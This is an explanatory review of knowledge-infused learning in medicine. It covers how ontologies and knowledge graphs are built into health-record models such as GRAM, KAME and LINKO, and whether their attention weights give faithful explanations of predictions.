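# Knowledge-infused learning in medicine: how curated knowledge enters neural networks, and whether it explains their predictions

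## Medical knowledge, neural networks and what counts as an explanation

Knowledge-infused learning is a family of methods that combine a neural network with knowledge that people have written down. In medicine, that knowledge includes disease classifications, graphs of how drugs and conditions relate, maps of biological pathways, screening questionnaires and clinical rules. Researchers hope these methods will produce more accurate predictions, especially where there are few patients to learn from, and predictions that clinicians can understand. Gains in accuracy are fairly easy to measure, but it is harder to establish whether an explanation is good, partly because "good" can mean several things.

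### One patient's record

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's medical history in digital form. Most models in this field treat it as a sequence of visits, each with a set of codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. For example, an invented patient has two hospital visits. The first has one diagnosis code, 250.00, and the second has two, 038.42 and V66.7. A hospital wants a neural network to estimate the chance that this patient will die within six months.

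A plain network receives a visit as a row of thousands of numbers, one for each possible code, with a 1 for every code present and a 0 everywhere else. The row doesn't include the codes' digits, so every code is equally far from every other, and 038.42 is no closer to 038.0 than to the code for a broken wrist. The network has to learn any similarity between codes from the patients in its training data, and a rare code may appear in only a few of them.

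A clinician starts out knowing far more about these codes. Code 250.00 is type 2 diabetes without complications. Code 038.42 is septicaemia, a bloodstream infection, due to the bacterium *E. coli*, and 038.0 is septicaemia due to streptococcus, so two patients with these codes face much the same danger. The clinician also knows that diabetes makes serious infections more likely. Code V66.7 records palliative care rather than a disease, which suggests that the doctors already expected the patient to die.

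### Where the knowledge is written down

The codes above come from ICD-9-CM, the American clinical version of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). US hospitals used it until 2015, when they moved to ICD-10. ICD-9-CM has over 14,000 diagnosis codes, which is too many for most statistics. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) therefore publishes the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), which groups the codes into a few hundred clinically meaningful categories. *Clinical Classifications for Health Policy Research, Version 2*, an early version from AHRQ's predecessor, AHCPR, lists 010.00, 010.01 and dozens of other codes under its first category, "Tuberculosis".

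CCS also has a hierarchical version. In AHCPR's *Expanded diagnosis categories*, infectious diseases include bacterial infections, which include tuberculosis and septicaemia, and septicaemia includes the *E. coli* (038.42) and streptococcal (038.0) forms. A program can follow these links to work out that the two forms of septicaemia share a parent and are more distantly related to tuberculosis. GRAM, an influential model for health records, builds its representation of each diagnosis from this kind of chain of ancestors.

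SNOMED CT is a much more detailed ontology (a curated list of concepts and their relations), which clinicians use to record findings as well as diseases. BioPortal's *SNOMED CT* gives diabetes mellitus the identifier 73211009, and TermHub lists type 2 diabetes (44054006) as one kind of diabetes mellitus. Most links in an ontology are of this "is a kind of" type, but SNOMED CT has others. For example, Find-A-Code's *73211009 diabetes mellitus* links the disease to the endocrine system as its "finding site".

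The same disease therefore has different codes in different systems. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), links these codes. NLM defines a UMLS concept as a single meaning and all its names in the source vocabularies, and gives each concept a unique identifier. According to AutoICD API's *Unified Medical Language System (UMLS)*, the identifier for type 2 diabetes is C0011860, and the UMLS has more than 220 source vocabularies.

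Reactome, which covers a different level of biology, is a curated database of molecular pathways, the chains of reactions by which cells carry out their functions. For example, "Apoptosis", the orderly self-destruction of a cell, is part of the broader pathway "Programmed Cell Death". Each pathway lists the genes and proteins involved, so researchers can use Reactome to connect a mutation in a tumour to a process that a biologist recognises.

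All of these sources can take the form of triples, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a second entity. Two examples are (type 2 diabetes, is a, diabetes mellitus) and (diabetes mellitus, finding site, endocrine structure). A set of triples makes a knowledge graph, with entities as nodes and relations as links. PrimeKG, a large graph described in *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati, 2026), merges 20 curated sources into more than 129,000 nodes and 4 million links among diseases, drugs, proteins and anatomical structures.

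### How a network computes with codes and graphs

A network works only with numbers, so it cannot use a triple directly. The usual first step is to represent each concept as an embedding, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that concepts with similar consequences tend to end up with similar lists. Researchers can also supply embeddings from outside the network, such as ones that already place the two kinds of septicaemia close together.

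The simplest way to represent a visit is to add up the embeddings of its codes. A recurrent network then reads the visits in order and updates a running summary, $h_t$, at each visit $v_t$ using a learned function, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, v_t)$. The model uses the last summary to make its prediction. An LSTM is a common kind of recurrent network with extra components for retaining information over long sequences.

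Addition treats every code alike, and attention is a way to avoid that. The network computes a relevance score $s_i$ for each input and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The combined representation is the weighted sum of the inputs' embeddings. If our patient's three codes had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Researchers dispute whether such weights should be interpreted as the reasons for a prediction. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, apply attention repeatedly in a stack of blocks, so that the representation of each word draws on the others.

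A graph neural network uses the links of a graph to update each node's embedding in rounds. Each round combines the node's embedding with a summary of its neighbours' embeddings, often an average, and passes the result through a learned transformation. The first round brings in information from direct neighbours, and the second adds information from the neighbours of those neighbours. After two rounds, the embedding for *E. coli* septicaemia therefore includes information from streptococcal septicaemia, passed through their shared parent.

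### The hospital data and the scores

Many experiments in this field use the same two public datasets. MIMIC-III holds de-identified records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, from 2001 to 2012. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same hospital, starts in 2008 and extends beyond intensive care. The shared data make it easier to compare models, but success on both datasets shows only that a method works at one American teaching hospital.

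Three scores recur. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients die, and that a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom are among the 50. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who die, is 0.30. Its recall, the share of deaths that it flags, is 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.30 \times 0.60}{0.30 + 0.60} = 0.40$$

Plain accuracy would mislead here. The model classifies 91% of patients correctly, while a rule that flags nobody gets 95%.

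F1 depends on where the hospital sets the threshold for a flag, while the other two scores cover all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, 0.05 in this example, so an AUPRC of 0.40 could be good for a rare outcome and poor for a common one.

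In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC-IV to predict death among patients with acute heart failure. When they added representations informed by SNOMED CT to their models, AUROC rose from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77. This recent example suggests the size of gain to expect, which is useful but modest: roughly three more correctly ordered pairs of patients in every hundred.

### The name and its three levels

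People combined neural networks with written knowledge long before "knowledge-infused learning" became a research programme in late 2019, largely through one group at the University of South Carolina. The position paper *Knowledge Infused Learning (K-IL)* (Kursuncu, Gaur and Sheth, 2020; first posted in December 2019) proposed it as a way to reduce networks' dependence on large datasets, cut false alarms and make models explainable. *Shades of Knowledge-Infused Learning for Enhancing Deep Learning* (Sheth, Gaur, Kursuncu and Wickramarachchi, 2019) arranged the methods along a continuum from shallow to semi-deep to deep.

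Shallow infusion uses knowledge to change what goes into the network but leaves the learning itself unchanged. In their own example, Kursuncu and colleagues matched Reddit posts to 20 mental disorders from the DSM-5, the standard American psychiatric manual. They used medical knowledge graphs to re-weight the embeddings of the posts, and reported that false alarms fell from 13% to 2.5%. Elsewhere in the same paper they give the reduction as 30%, which matches neither the absolute drop of 10.5 percentage points nor the relative drop of about 80%, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

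Semi-deep infusion brings knowledge into the attention mechanism or into constraints on learning. Kursuncu and colleagues put K-BERT in this category, a language model that inserts relevant triples into the sentence it is processing. *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical example in which an LSTM reads a health record. At each medical event, the model looks up the part of a knowledge graph around that event, with relations such as "causes" and "is caused by", and computes an attention score from it.

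Deep infusion is meant to put knowledge inside the hidden layers, with more abstract knowledge matched to more abstract layers. For this level the 2020 paper has a proposal and no experimental results. The design adds a layer just before the output. It takes the network's last two hidden vectors, $h_{T-1}$ and $h_T$, and a vector $K_e$ that represents the relevant part of a knowledge graph. Training then minimises

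$$D_{KL}(h_T \,\|\, K_e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(h_T \,\|\, K_e) < D_{KL}(h_{T-1} \,\|\, K_e)$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Put simply, training pulls the last hidden vector towards the knowledge vector and requires it to end up closer than the vector before it. The gradient of this loss adjusts a set of weights, the layer multiplies $h_T$ by those weights, and the product goes to the classifier.

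It is hard to see how a clinician would get an explanation from this. $K_e$ is a sum over many pairs of concepts, so the individual facts have merged into one list of numbers before they reach the layer. Gaur, Faldu and Sheth (2020), in *Semantics of the Black-Box*, suggested recovering an explanation by comparing the hidden layers with the graph and printing the concepts that the model appears to be learning. But a hidden vector can resemble a concept's embedding even if the concept had no effect on the prediction.

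The boundaries between the levels also differ between papers. Dash and colleagues class a model that adds knowledge at the output layer as shallow, although the 2020 proposal for deep infusion adds it right next to that layer. Roy, Zi and colleagues (2023) revised the scheme for transformers so that shallow infusion adds knowledge to the representations at the first block, and semi-deep infusion also adds it to that block's attention matrix. The definition of deep infusion has changed less. In the chapter *Deep Knowledge-Infused Learning* of their guidebook to the field (Cambridge University Press, April 2026), Gaur and Sheth define it as a paradigm that couples a network's latent representation (its hidden vectors) with knowledge graphs through the semantic relationships between entities. Gaur, Faldu and Sheth used almost the same words in 2020. This definition states an aim but doesn't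 specify what the coupling computes, so the levels indicate roughly where knowledge enters a model but little about what it does there.

### The promise of user-level explainability

Explanation was part of the case for knowledge infusion from the start. Gaur, Gunaratna and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Infused Learning*, list "user-level explainability" among its benefits, alongside better performance with less training and more control over a system's behaviour. Gaur and Sheth (2023), in *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems*, contrast it with system-level explainability. They use this term for techniques that probe a finished model, for instance by displaying its attention or fitting a simpler model that imitates it. A user-level explanation would give doctors and patients relevant information in concepts they already use, such as the items of a depression questionnaire.

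There is a strong argument for this. In *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI*, Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2021) point out that a score for each word in a clinical note is of little use to a doctor, who reasons with diagnoses and guidelines. They also claim that users do not seek to understand the inner workings of an AI system. If so, an explanation in medical terms might be enough.

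Besides clinical vocabulary, Gaur and Sheth want explanations that help clinicians understand the system's process and that let people rely on the system enough to reduce their oversight and checking of its outputs. An explanation can justify less checking only if it is true of the model. They also concede that explanations produced after the fact may be coincidental and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Explanations in perfect clinical language can have the same problem.

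### Plausible, faithful and stable

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, which in medicine means that a clinician finds it sensible. It is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Gaur and colleagues adopted the same terms in 2020 and expected explanations to be both plausible and faithful.

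The invented patient shows how an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the network puts the risk of death at 0.80 and a separate component prints the explanation "septicaemia in a patient with diabetes". Any doctor would find this plausible. But if we delete the codes for septicaemia and diabetes from the record and run the same network again, the risk only falls to 0.78. If we restore them and delete V66.7, the palliative care code, it falls to 0.15. The network had relied almost wholly on the doctors' own expectation of death, which the explanation doesn't mention. At a hospital that seldom records palliative care, the network would miss dying patients with septicaemia, and nobody who had read its explanations would have expected this.

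Reading the explanation more carefully would not have helped. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words, and their performance would improve, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the prediction.

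Testing for faithfulness means changing the model or its inputs, as in the deletions above, and every such test rests on assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent thesis, notes that different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness and that their results can vary across tasks and models, and it treats the matter as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

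An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when the model is retrained from another random start. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, tested this on P-NET, a network for prostate cancer whose hidden units represent genes and Reactome pathways. They retrained it 50 times. Predictive power hardly changed, but the importance scores of a significant number of units varied, and in two layers the published model's top-ranked unit ranked second in the retrained models.

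When two retrained networks yield different explanations, each explanation can still be faithful to its own network, because the networks may really rely on different genes. But this instability means that a single training run can't support a conclusion about the disease. Some researchers also count instability as evidence against faithfulness. They assume that models with the same predictions must share the same reasoning, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spell out. P-NET gives some reason to doubt it, since a network with many informative inputs can reach similar accuracy in more than one way. Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since a program that printed "septicaemia" for every patient would be perfectly stable and explain nothing.

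### Why accuracy and explanation can move separately

Medical knowledge can improve a network's predictions without making them easier to interpret. If an ontology brings the embedding of a rare disease's code closer to those of related common diseases, the network can apply what it has learned about the common diseases to the rare one, and accuracy rises. But the network still computes its prediction through layers of arithmetic that no clinician can follow.

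Making a network easier to explain can also make it less accurate. A designer can force a network to predict only from scores for named clinical concepts, so that people can see exactly what the final step used, but accuracy drops if the list of concepts omits something useful in the raw data. Explanations can also become more appealing without any change to the predictions. In NEURON, the predictive model uses the SNOMED CT representations, while a language model turns numerical attributions and the patient's notes into prose. Using a different language model would change the wording of every explanation but not the risk estimates. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that this prose did much better than the numerical attributions alone on what they call human-aligned metrics. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, such a result is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it doesn't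 test whether they are faithful.

Even a clear rise in accuracy does not establish that the medical content was responsible. Adding a graph to a network also adds parameters, restricts which units can interact and changes how training proceeds, and any of these might help by itself. To test for this, researchers can use a random-knowledge control, training the model once without a graph, once with the real graph and once with a random graph of the same size and shape, keeping everything else the same. If the real graph beats the random one, its facts mattered. If both beat the plain model by the same margin, the gain probably came from the structure. In *KnowsTFM* (2026), a study of small models for tabular data, PrimeKG significantly improved on ordinary fine-tuning but did not differ significantly from a random graph of equal density. In *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), a study of agents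 learning in a simulated grid world, the benefit collapsed when the researchers shuffled the links, even when every entity kept the same number of them. If a random graph also changes how many links each node has, any difference in accuracy has two possible causes. The control tests only accuracy, not explanations. A model trained on a shuffled graph can still produce explanations in fluent medical language, because the nodes keep labels such as "septicaemia" and "diabetes".

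## Building the representation of a diagnosis from its place in an ontology

An ontology should be most useful for rare codes. An earlier recurrent network had failed to predict rare conditions such as leukodystrophy and autistic disorder, partly because it had so few cases to learn from. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed *GRAM* with rare codes in mind. It combines each code's own embedding with those of its ancestors, which cover far more records. Their experiments compare the real ontology with random ancestors and with a much simpler way of using the same hierarchy.

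### From a code to a prediction

GRAM takes its hierarchy from the multi-level version of CCS, though Choi and colleagues got similar results with the ICD-9 hierarchy. The codes in patients' records are the leaves, and the categories above them are their ancestors. Every code and category has its own "basic embedding", $e$, of a few hundred numbers.

For each code $i$, the model scores how relevant each ancestor $j$ is. A small neural network with one hidden layer computes the score from the two basic embeddings:

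$$f(e_i, e_j) = u^\top \tanh(W[e_i; e_j] + b)$$

Here $[e_i; e_j]$ is the two lists joined end to end, and training sets the values of $W$, $b$ and $u$. The code also receives a score for itself. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the final representation of the code is the weighted sum

$$g_i = \sum_{j \in A(i)} \alpha_{ij}\, e_j$$

where $A(i)$ contains the code and all its ancestors.

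Suppose that code 038.42, *E. coli* septicaemia, has a score of 0.2 for itself, 1.1 for its parent, septicaemia, and 2.0 for its grandparent, bacterial infection. The real hierarchy continues upwards, but three nodes are enough here. The exponentials of the scores are 1.22, 3.00 and 7.39, which add up to 11.61, so the weights are about 0.11, 0.26 and 0.64. If the basic embeddings had only two numbers each, the sum might look like this:

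$$0.105\,(0.9, -0.4) + 0.259\,(0.5, 0.6) + 0.636\,(0.2, 0.8) \approx (0.35, 0.62)$$

The model would then treat *E. coli* septicaemia largely as a bacterial infection, with a little detail about which one.

GRAM represents a visit by adding up the final representations of the visit's codes and applying tanh, which maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. A recurrent network then summarises the visits, and a last layer turns the summary into a probability for each diagnosis at the next visit.

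All these parts train together. When the model makes a mistake about a patient with *E. coli* septicaemia, the correction also changes the embedding for septicaemia in general, which changes the representation of every other kind of septicaemia. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, describe the benefit of this sharing statistically. They treat the embedding of a concept that occurs $n$ times as its true meaning plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$, so a category with 500 occurrences has a hundredth of the noise variance of a code with five. But the category's embedding contains no information about how the code differs from its siblings.

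### Starting values from co-occurrence

Plain GRAM starts its basic embeddings from random numbers, while a second version, GRAM+, starts them from counts of which concepts occur together. Doctors seldom record broad categories, so Choi and colleagues added the ancestors of every code to each visit before counting, which gives broad categories the highest counts. For example, if a visit contains *E. coli* septicaemia and tuberculosis, "bacterial infection" is added twice, once for each disease, so its co-occurrence with *E. coli* septicaemia in that visit is 1 × 2 = 2.

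GloVe, an algorithm for learning word embeddings, then adjusts the embeddings until the product $e_i^\top e_j$, plus a constant for each concept, is close to the logarithm of the pair's total count. Training on the prediction task changes the embeddings further. GRAM+ thus has two advantages over a plain network. It uses the hierarchy, and its embeddings are already fitted to statistics about the hospital's own patients when training starts.

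### Three experiments and two controls

In two of the experiments, the model predicted the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, grouped into 283 CCS categories. One used data on 258,555 patients aged 50 to 90 from the Sutter Palo Alto Medical Foundation, who averaged 54 visits each. The other used data on 7,499 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, who averaged fewer than three visits. In the third experiment, the model predicted the onset of heart failure, using data on 3,408 Sutter patients who developed it and about 27,000 matched controls.

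The simplest baseline was a plain recurrent network with no ontology. RandomDAG was GRAM with five random CCS categories as the ancestors of each code (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a hierarchy in which a node may have several parents). SimpleRollUp replaced every diagnosis code with its parent category, which cut the MIMIC-III vocabulary from 4,893 codes to 526, and fed the result to the plain network. Choi and colleagues tuned the models for each task and gave them similar numbers of parameters.

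For the diagnosis tasks, they sorted the diagnosis categories by frequency in the training data and split them into five bands, with the rarest in the 0–20 band. The score is the share of actual diagnoses that appear among the model's top 20 predictions for MIMIC-III and top five for Sutter.

| Data | Band | GRAM+ | GRAM | SimpleRollUp | Plain network | RandomDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0–20 | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.058 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
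| | 20–40 | 0.179 | 0.102 | 0.133 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| | 40–60 | 0.264 | 0.194 | 0.246 | 0.180 | 0.135 |
| | 60–80 | 0.249 | 0.230 | 0.267 | 0.237 | 0.151 |
| | 80–100 | 0.627 | 0.636 | 0.639 | 0.624 | 0.449 |
| Sutter | 0–20 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| | 20–40 | 0.324 | 0.299 | 0.308 | 0.269 | 0.270 |
| | 40–60 | 0.433 | 0.422 | 0.437 | 0.413 | 0.401 |
| | 60–80 | 0.424 | 0.419 | 0.433 | 0.423 | 0.406 |
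| | 80–100 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.492 | 0.495 | 0.485 |

The 10% gain for rare diseases that the paper highlights comes from the 20–40 band on MIMIC-III, where GRAM+ scored 0.179 and the plain network 0.073. Most of that gain came from the co-occurrence initialisation, since GRAM with random initialisation scored only 0.102. For the rarest diagnoses in the Sutter data, every model was nearly always wrong.

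RandomDAG also started from random values, so the fair comparison is with GRAM, not GRAM+. GRAM did better than RandomDAG in nine of the ten bands. RandomDAG did worse than the plain network in nine of ten, sometimes by a wide margin, so adding ancestors and attention did not help by itself. This is good evidence that the content of the hierarchy mattered. But RandomDAG gives each code its own random ancestors, so the codes no longer form consistent families at all. Keeping the tree intact and shuffling the codes among its leaves would have tested whether the families need to be medically correct.

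For heart failure, the researchers varied the share of the training data that the models could use. The scores are AUROC.

| Training data | GRAM+ | GRAM | SimpleRollUp | Plain network | RandomDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.780 | 0.781 | 0.764 |
| 30% | 0.831 | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0.807 | 0.799 |
| 50% | 0.839 | 0.837 | 0.818 | 0.816 | 0.814 |
| 100% | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.826 | 0.831 | 0.823 |

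GRAM with 30% of the data slightly outperformed the plain network with all of it, which could matter a great deal to a small hospital. The abstract reports a larger gain, a 3% improvement "using an order of magnitude less training data", but with a tenth of the data the lead over the plain network was 1.7 percentage points. The largest lead was 2.8 points, with a fifth of the data. Initialising from co-occurrence made almost no difference on this task. Choi and colleagues suggest that co-occurrence helps more when the target is itself a set of diagnoses that occur together.

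The tables in the paper have no error bars, so gaps of a few thousandths mean little.

### When the parent category is enough

SimpleRollUp is just a lookup table in front of an ordinary network, without attention or embeddings for ancestors. Yet it scored higher than GRAM in all ten bands of the diagnosis tasks. It also scored higher than GRAM+ in the bands with the most common diagnoses (two on MIMIC-III and three at Sutter), while GRAM+ scored higher only in bands with rarer diagnoses.

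The choice of target probably helped SimpleRollUp. The models had to predict broad CCS categories, so the fine detail in the input codes may have been of little use. Another baseline, RollUpRare, supports this explanation. It replaced a code with its parent only if the code was rare, and on MIMIC-III it scored 0.065 in the 20–40 band, no better than the plain network. If rolling up helped only with rare codes, RollUpRare should have improved too, so merging the common codes also seems to have helped.

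The result for heart failure was the opposite. SimpleRollUp did worse than GRAM at every training size, and when trained on all the data it did slightly worse than using no ontology. Some of the detail that SimpleRollUp discards may be useful for this task, and GRAM can keep that detail for one code while generalising from another. Whether learned attention is better than a simple lookup therefore depends on the task and on how rare the diagnoses are.

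### What the attention weights explain

Choi and colleagues present GRAM as interpretable for two reasons, its attention weights and the arrangement of its representations. They illustrate the weights with four diagnoses from the heart failure model:

- "Other pneumothorax" is rare and has five siblings, and most of its weight goes to its highest ancestor.
- A group of jaw-joint disorders is also rare but has 139 siblings, and its parent gets much of the weight. The parent has enough patients under it to have a reliable embedding.
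- Unspecified essential hypertension is very common and has two siblings, and nearly all its weight stays on the code itself.
- Influenza vaccination is fairly common and has 103 siblings. Its weights resemble those for the jaw-joint disorders, with slightly more on the code.

This behaviour is sensible, and the weights show how far GRAM generalises from a particular code. An auditor could use them to find diagnoses that the model hardly distinguishes from their neighbours. GRAM also uses these weights to compute its representations. Still, a weight of 0.64 doesn't mean that an ancestor supplies 64% of the representation, because the embeddings can differ in length. And four chosen examples can't establish how closely the weights follow frequency across thousands of codes.

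The weights cannot explain a prediction about one patient. The score $f(e_i, e_j)$ depends only on the embeddings of the code and its ancestor, which are fixed once training ends. Every patient with code 038.42 therefore gets the same three weights, whatever their age or the rest of their record. In the invented patient's second visit, the weights would show that the model represents *E. coli* septicaemia mostly as a bacterial infection. But GRAM adds the codes in a visit together without weighting them, so the weights would not show whether the infection or the palliative care code raised the estimated risk of death.

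### Why the diseases form clusters

The second argument for interpretability is a plot of the final representations of 2,000 diseases. Choi and colleagues projected them onto a plane with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items close together, and coloured each disease by its top-level CCS category. GRAM and GRAM+ produced clear single-colour clusters, while the plain network and RandomDAG did not.

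Much of this follows from the formula. Suppose that two siblings, $i$ and $k$, have the same ancestors and the same weights, with weight $\alpha$ on the code itself. The ancestors' terms are then identical and cancel when we subtract one representation from the other:

$$g_i - g_k = \alpha\,(e_i - e_k)$$

In the earlier example, $\alpha$ was 0.105. If streptococcal septicaemia had the basic embedding (−0.7, 0.3) and the same weights, the two diseases' basic embeddings would be 1.75 apart and their final representations 0.18 apart. Real siblings won't have equal weights, but any substantial weight on shared ancestors brings their representations closer together. The plot's colours come from the same CCS hierarchy that supplied the ancestors, so the agreement is unsurprising.

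SMI, a method from Song and colleagues, builds its representations without patient data or training. It uses BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, to embed the name of each category on a code's path through CCS, then adds these embeddings up. Summing along the path was enough to produce clusters. The silhouette score, which measures how compact and separate the disease groups are on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.52, compared with 0.04 for BioBERT's embeddings of the code names alone.

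Choi and colleagues go further and infer that medically meaningful representations are "necessary" for accurate prediction from scarce data. Clusters do show that a model has learned the ontology's structure, but *KAME* (Ma, You and colleagues, 2018) reports results that count against a general link between clusters and accuracy. On records of diabetes patients, GRAM's representations formed clusters, while those of two recurrent networks with attention over past visits did not. Yet both networks were more accurate than GRAM when each model could make five guesses, and GRAM was only narrowly ahead of them with ten.

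### How KAME, HAP and G-BERT changed the design

In GRAM, the ontology affects the prediction only through the representations of the codes. KAME, the model from Ma and colleagues, uses it a second time. It starts with GRAM's representations and a recurrent network, whose summary $h_t$ covers the patient's history up to the current visit. It then collects the ancestors of all the codes in that visit, transforms each ancestor's embedding into a vector $L_n$, and compares it with the summary:

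$$\alpha_n = \frac{e^{h_t^\top L_n}}{\sum_m e^{h_t^\top L_m}}, \qquad k_t = \sum_n \alpha_n L_n$$

The last layer makes its prediction from $h_t$ and the "knowledge vector" $k_t$ joined together. Without $k_t$, the model is GRAM again.

This attention is patient-specific. Two patients may have the same septicaemia code today, but if one has a history of diabetes and the other of cancer, their summaries differ, and so can their weights. These weights come much closer to explaining an individual prediction than GRAM's do. The explanation is still incomplete because $h_t$ also reaches the last layer directly, so a diagnosis can change the prediction even if its ancestors get almost no weight.

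Ma and colleagues illustrate the weights with two patients. For one, who has lung cancer, KAME puts a weight of 0.98 on "secondary malignancies", and the next visit includes secondary cancers of the pleura and the peritoneum. But "secondary malignancies" is the category of those later cancers, and it is not an ancestor of any code listed for the current visit. For the other patient, KAME puts a small weight on low potassium, a diagnosis that also appears only in the next visit's list. The lists may be abridged, since visits in this dataset average 13 codes and these have three and four. As printed, though, the examples can't show that the model anticipated anything.

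KAME was more accurate than GRAM overall on all three datasets tested. The gain was largest for the rarest quarter of diagnoses in a set of Medicaid insurance claims, where accuracy with 20 guesses rose from 0.056 to 0.254. But GRAM was more accurate for the rarest quarter of diagnoses in MIMIC-III.

GRAM treats a code's ancestors as an unordered set. HAP, which Zhang, King and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead passes information through the hierarchy level by level, up from children to parents and down from parents to children (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Ontology Integration with Dual-Axis Propagation for Medical Concept Representation*). Information from the embedding of streptococcal septicaemia can thus travel up to septicaemia and then down to *E. coli* septicaemia. In GRAM, siblings influence each other only indirectly, by changing their shared ancestors'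 embeddings during training.

G-BERT, from Shang and colleagues in 2019, recommends drugs and uses a transformer in place of the recurrent network. The transformer takes as input embeddings that a graph neural network computes from the ontology. Before learning to recommend drugs, the model is pretrained in the style of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden parts of its input. The ontology part of both HAP and G-BERT builds general representations of medical codes, so its attention weights have the same limitation as GRAM's. A later model, GraphCare, gives each patient a separate graph instead.

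### LINKO and its successors in 2026

LINKO, the 2025 model from Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, joins the hierarchies of diagnoses, procedures and drugs. An OpenAI text-embedding model first turns a short description of each concept, including the names of its ancestors, into a starting embedding. LINKO then passes information between concepts at the same level that often occur in the same visits, such as a group of heart diseases and a group of heart drugs. Next it passes information up from children to parents, then back down to the codes using GRAM's weighted sum. A separate model, such as a transformer, uses the finished representations to make predictions.

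The researchers predicted individual diagnosis codes at the next visit, which is far harder than predicting a few hundred categories. On MIMIC-IV, AUPRC was 0.285 for a transformer with no ontology, 0.300 for HAP, 0.301 for G-BERT and 0.324 for LINKO. When they removed the sideways links from LINKO, its AUPRC fell to 0.301 on MIMIC-IV and from 0.318 to 0.294 on MIMIC-III, where HAP scored 0.293.

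LINKO's advantage over HAP therefore depends heavily on the sideways links, which come from counts in the hospital's records rather than from experts. But removing only the links between broader categories reduced performance more than removing only those between individual codes, so the ontology's curated grouping seems to make the counts more useful.

The same group moved further from curated hierarchies in *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026), which presents MedCO. The method starts with pairs of codes that occur together, or in consecutive visits, more often than expected by chance. A language model then labels each pair with a relation from a fixed list, such as "treats" or "causes", and writes a description of every code. A smaller language model and a graph neural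 network learn the final embeddings together. Two clinicians rated the correctness of 50 of the labelled relations at 4.84 out of 5 on average. The sample came from the ten most frequent types of relation, so the rating is weaker evidence about rarer types. MedCO outperformed LINKO on both MIMIC datasets by about two points of AUPRC. But most of its knowledge comes from patient statistics and a language model rather than from what experts have written, so it is a borderline case of knowledge-infused learning.

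*Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (Thukral, Kang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the older idea of borrowing from ancestors works without elaborate attention. It tests adding embeddings for the first one, two and three characters of an ICD-10 code to the embedding of the code itself, so that a fractured femur, S72.001A, also receives the embeddings for S, S7 and S72. This needs no ontology file, because the characters already contain a rough hierarchy. On MIMIC-IV, AUROC for readmission within 30 days rose from 0.681 to 0.692 with all three prefixes, and for emergency admission from 0.768 to 0.794 with the three-character prefix alone.

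Thukral and colleagues also tested a graph model that uses the official ICD chapters and blocks. Across the graph and prefix models, adding the hierarchy brought a statistically significant gain in 26 of 28 comparisons. The gains were less consistent when they froze the trained models and applied them to intensive-care patients from other American hospitals. There, six of seven graph versions still benefited from the hierarchy, but only one of seven prefix versions did. All of these comparisons are with a model that has no hierarchy, and none is with a model that has a random hierarchy.

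SMI is simpler still because it weights every level of the hierarchy equally. On MIMIC-IV, it raised the AUROC for predicting death within 90 days of discharge from BioBERT's 0.861 to 0.874. The share of rare drugs that appeared in the top 15 recommendations rose from 37.6% to 41.4%. A version with one adjustable weight per level, shared by all codes, did slightly better. These gains did not require the separate weights that GRAM computes for every code.

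### GRAM as a baseline for later models

Later researchers have often rerun GRAM to compare it with their own models. The table shows GRAM's scores beside those of a model that uses no ontology and the newer model from the same paper. Scores are comparable only within a row. Precision at 5 is the share of a model's top five guesses that are correct, adjusted for visits with fewer than five diagnoses.

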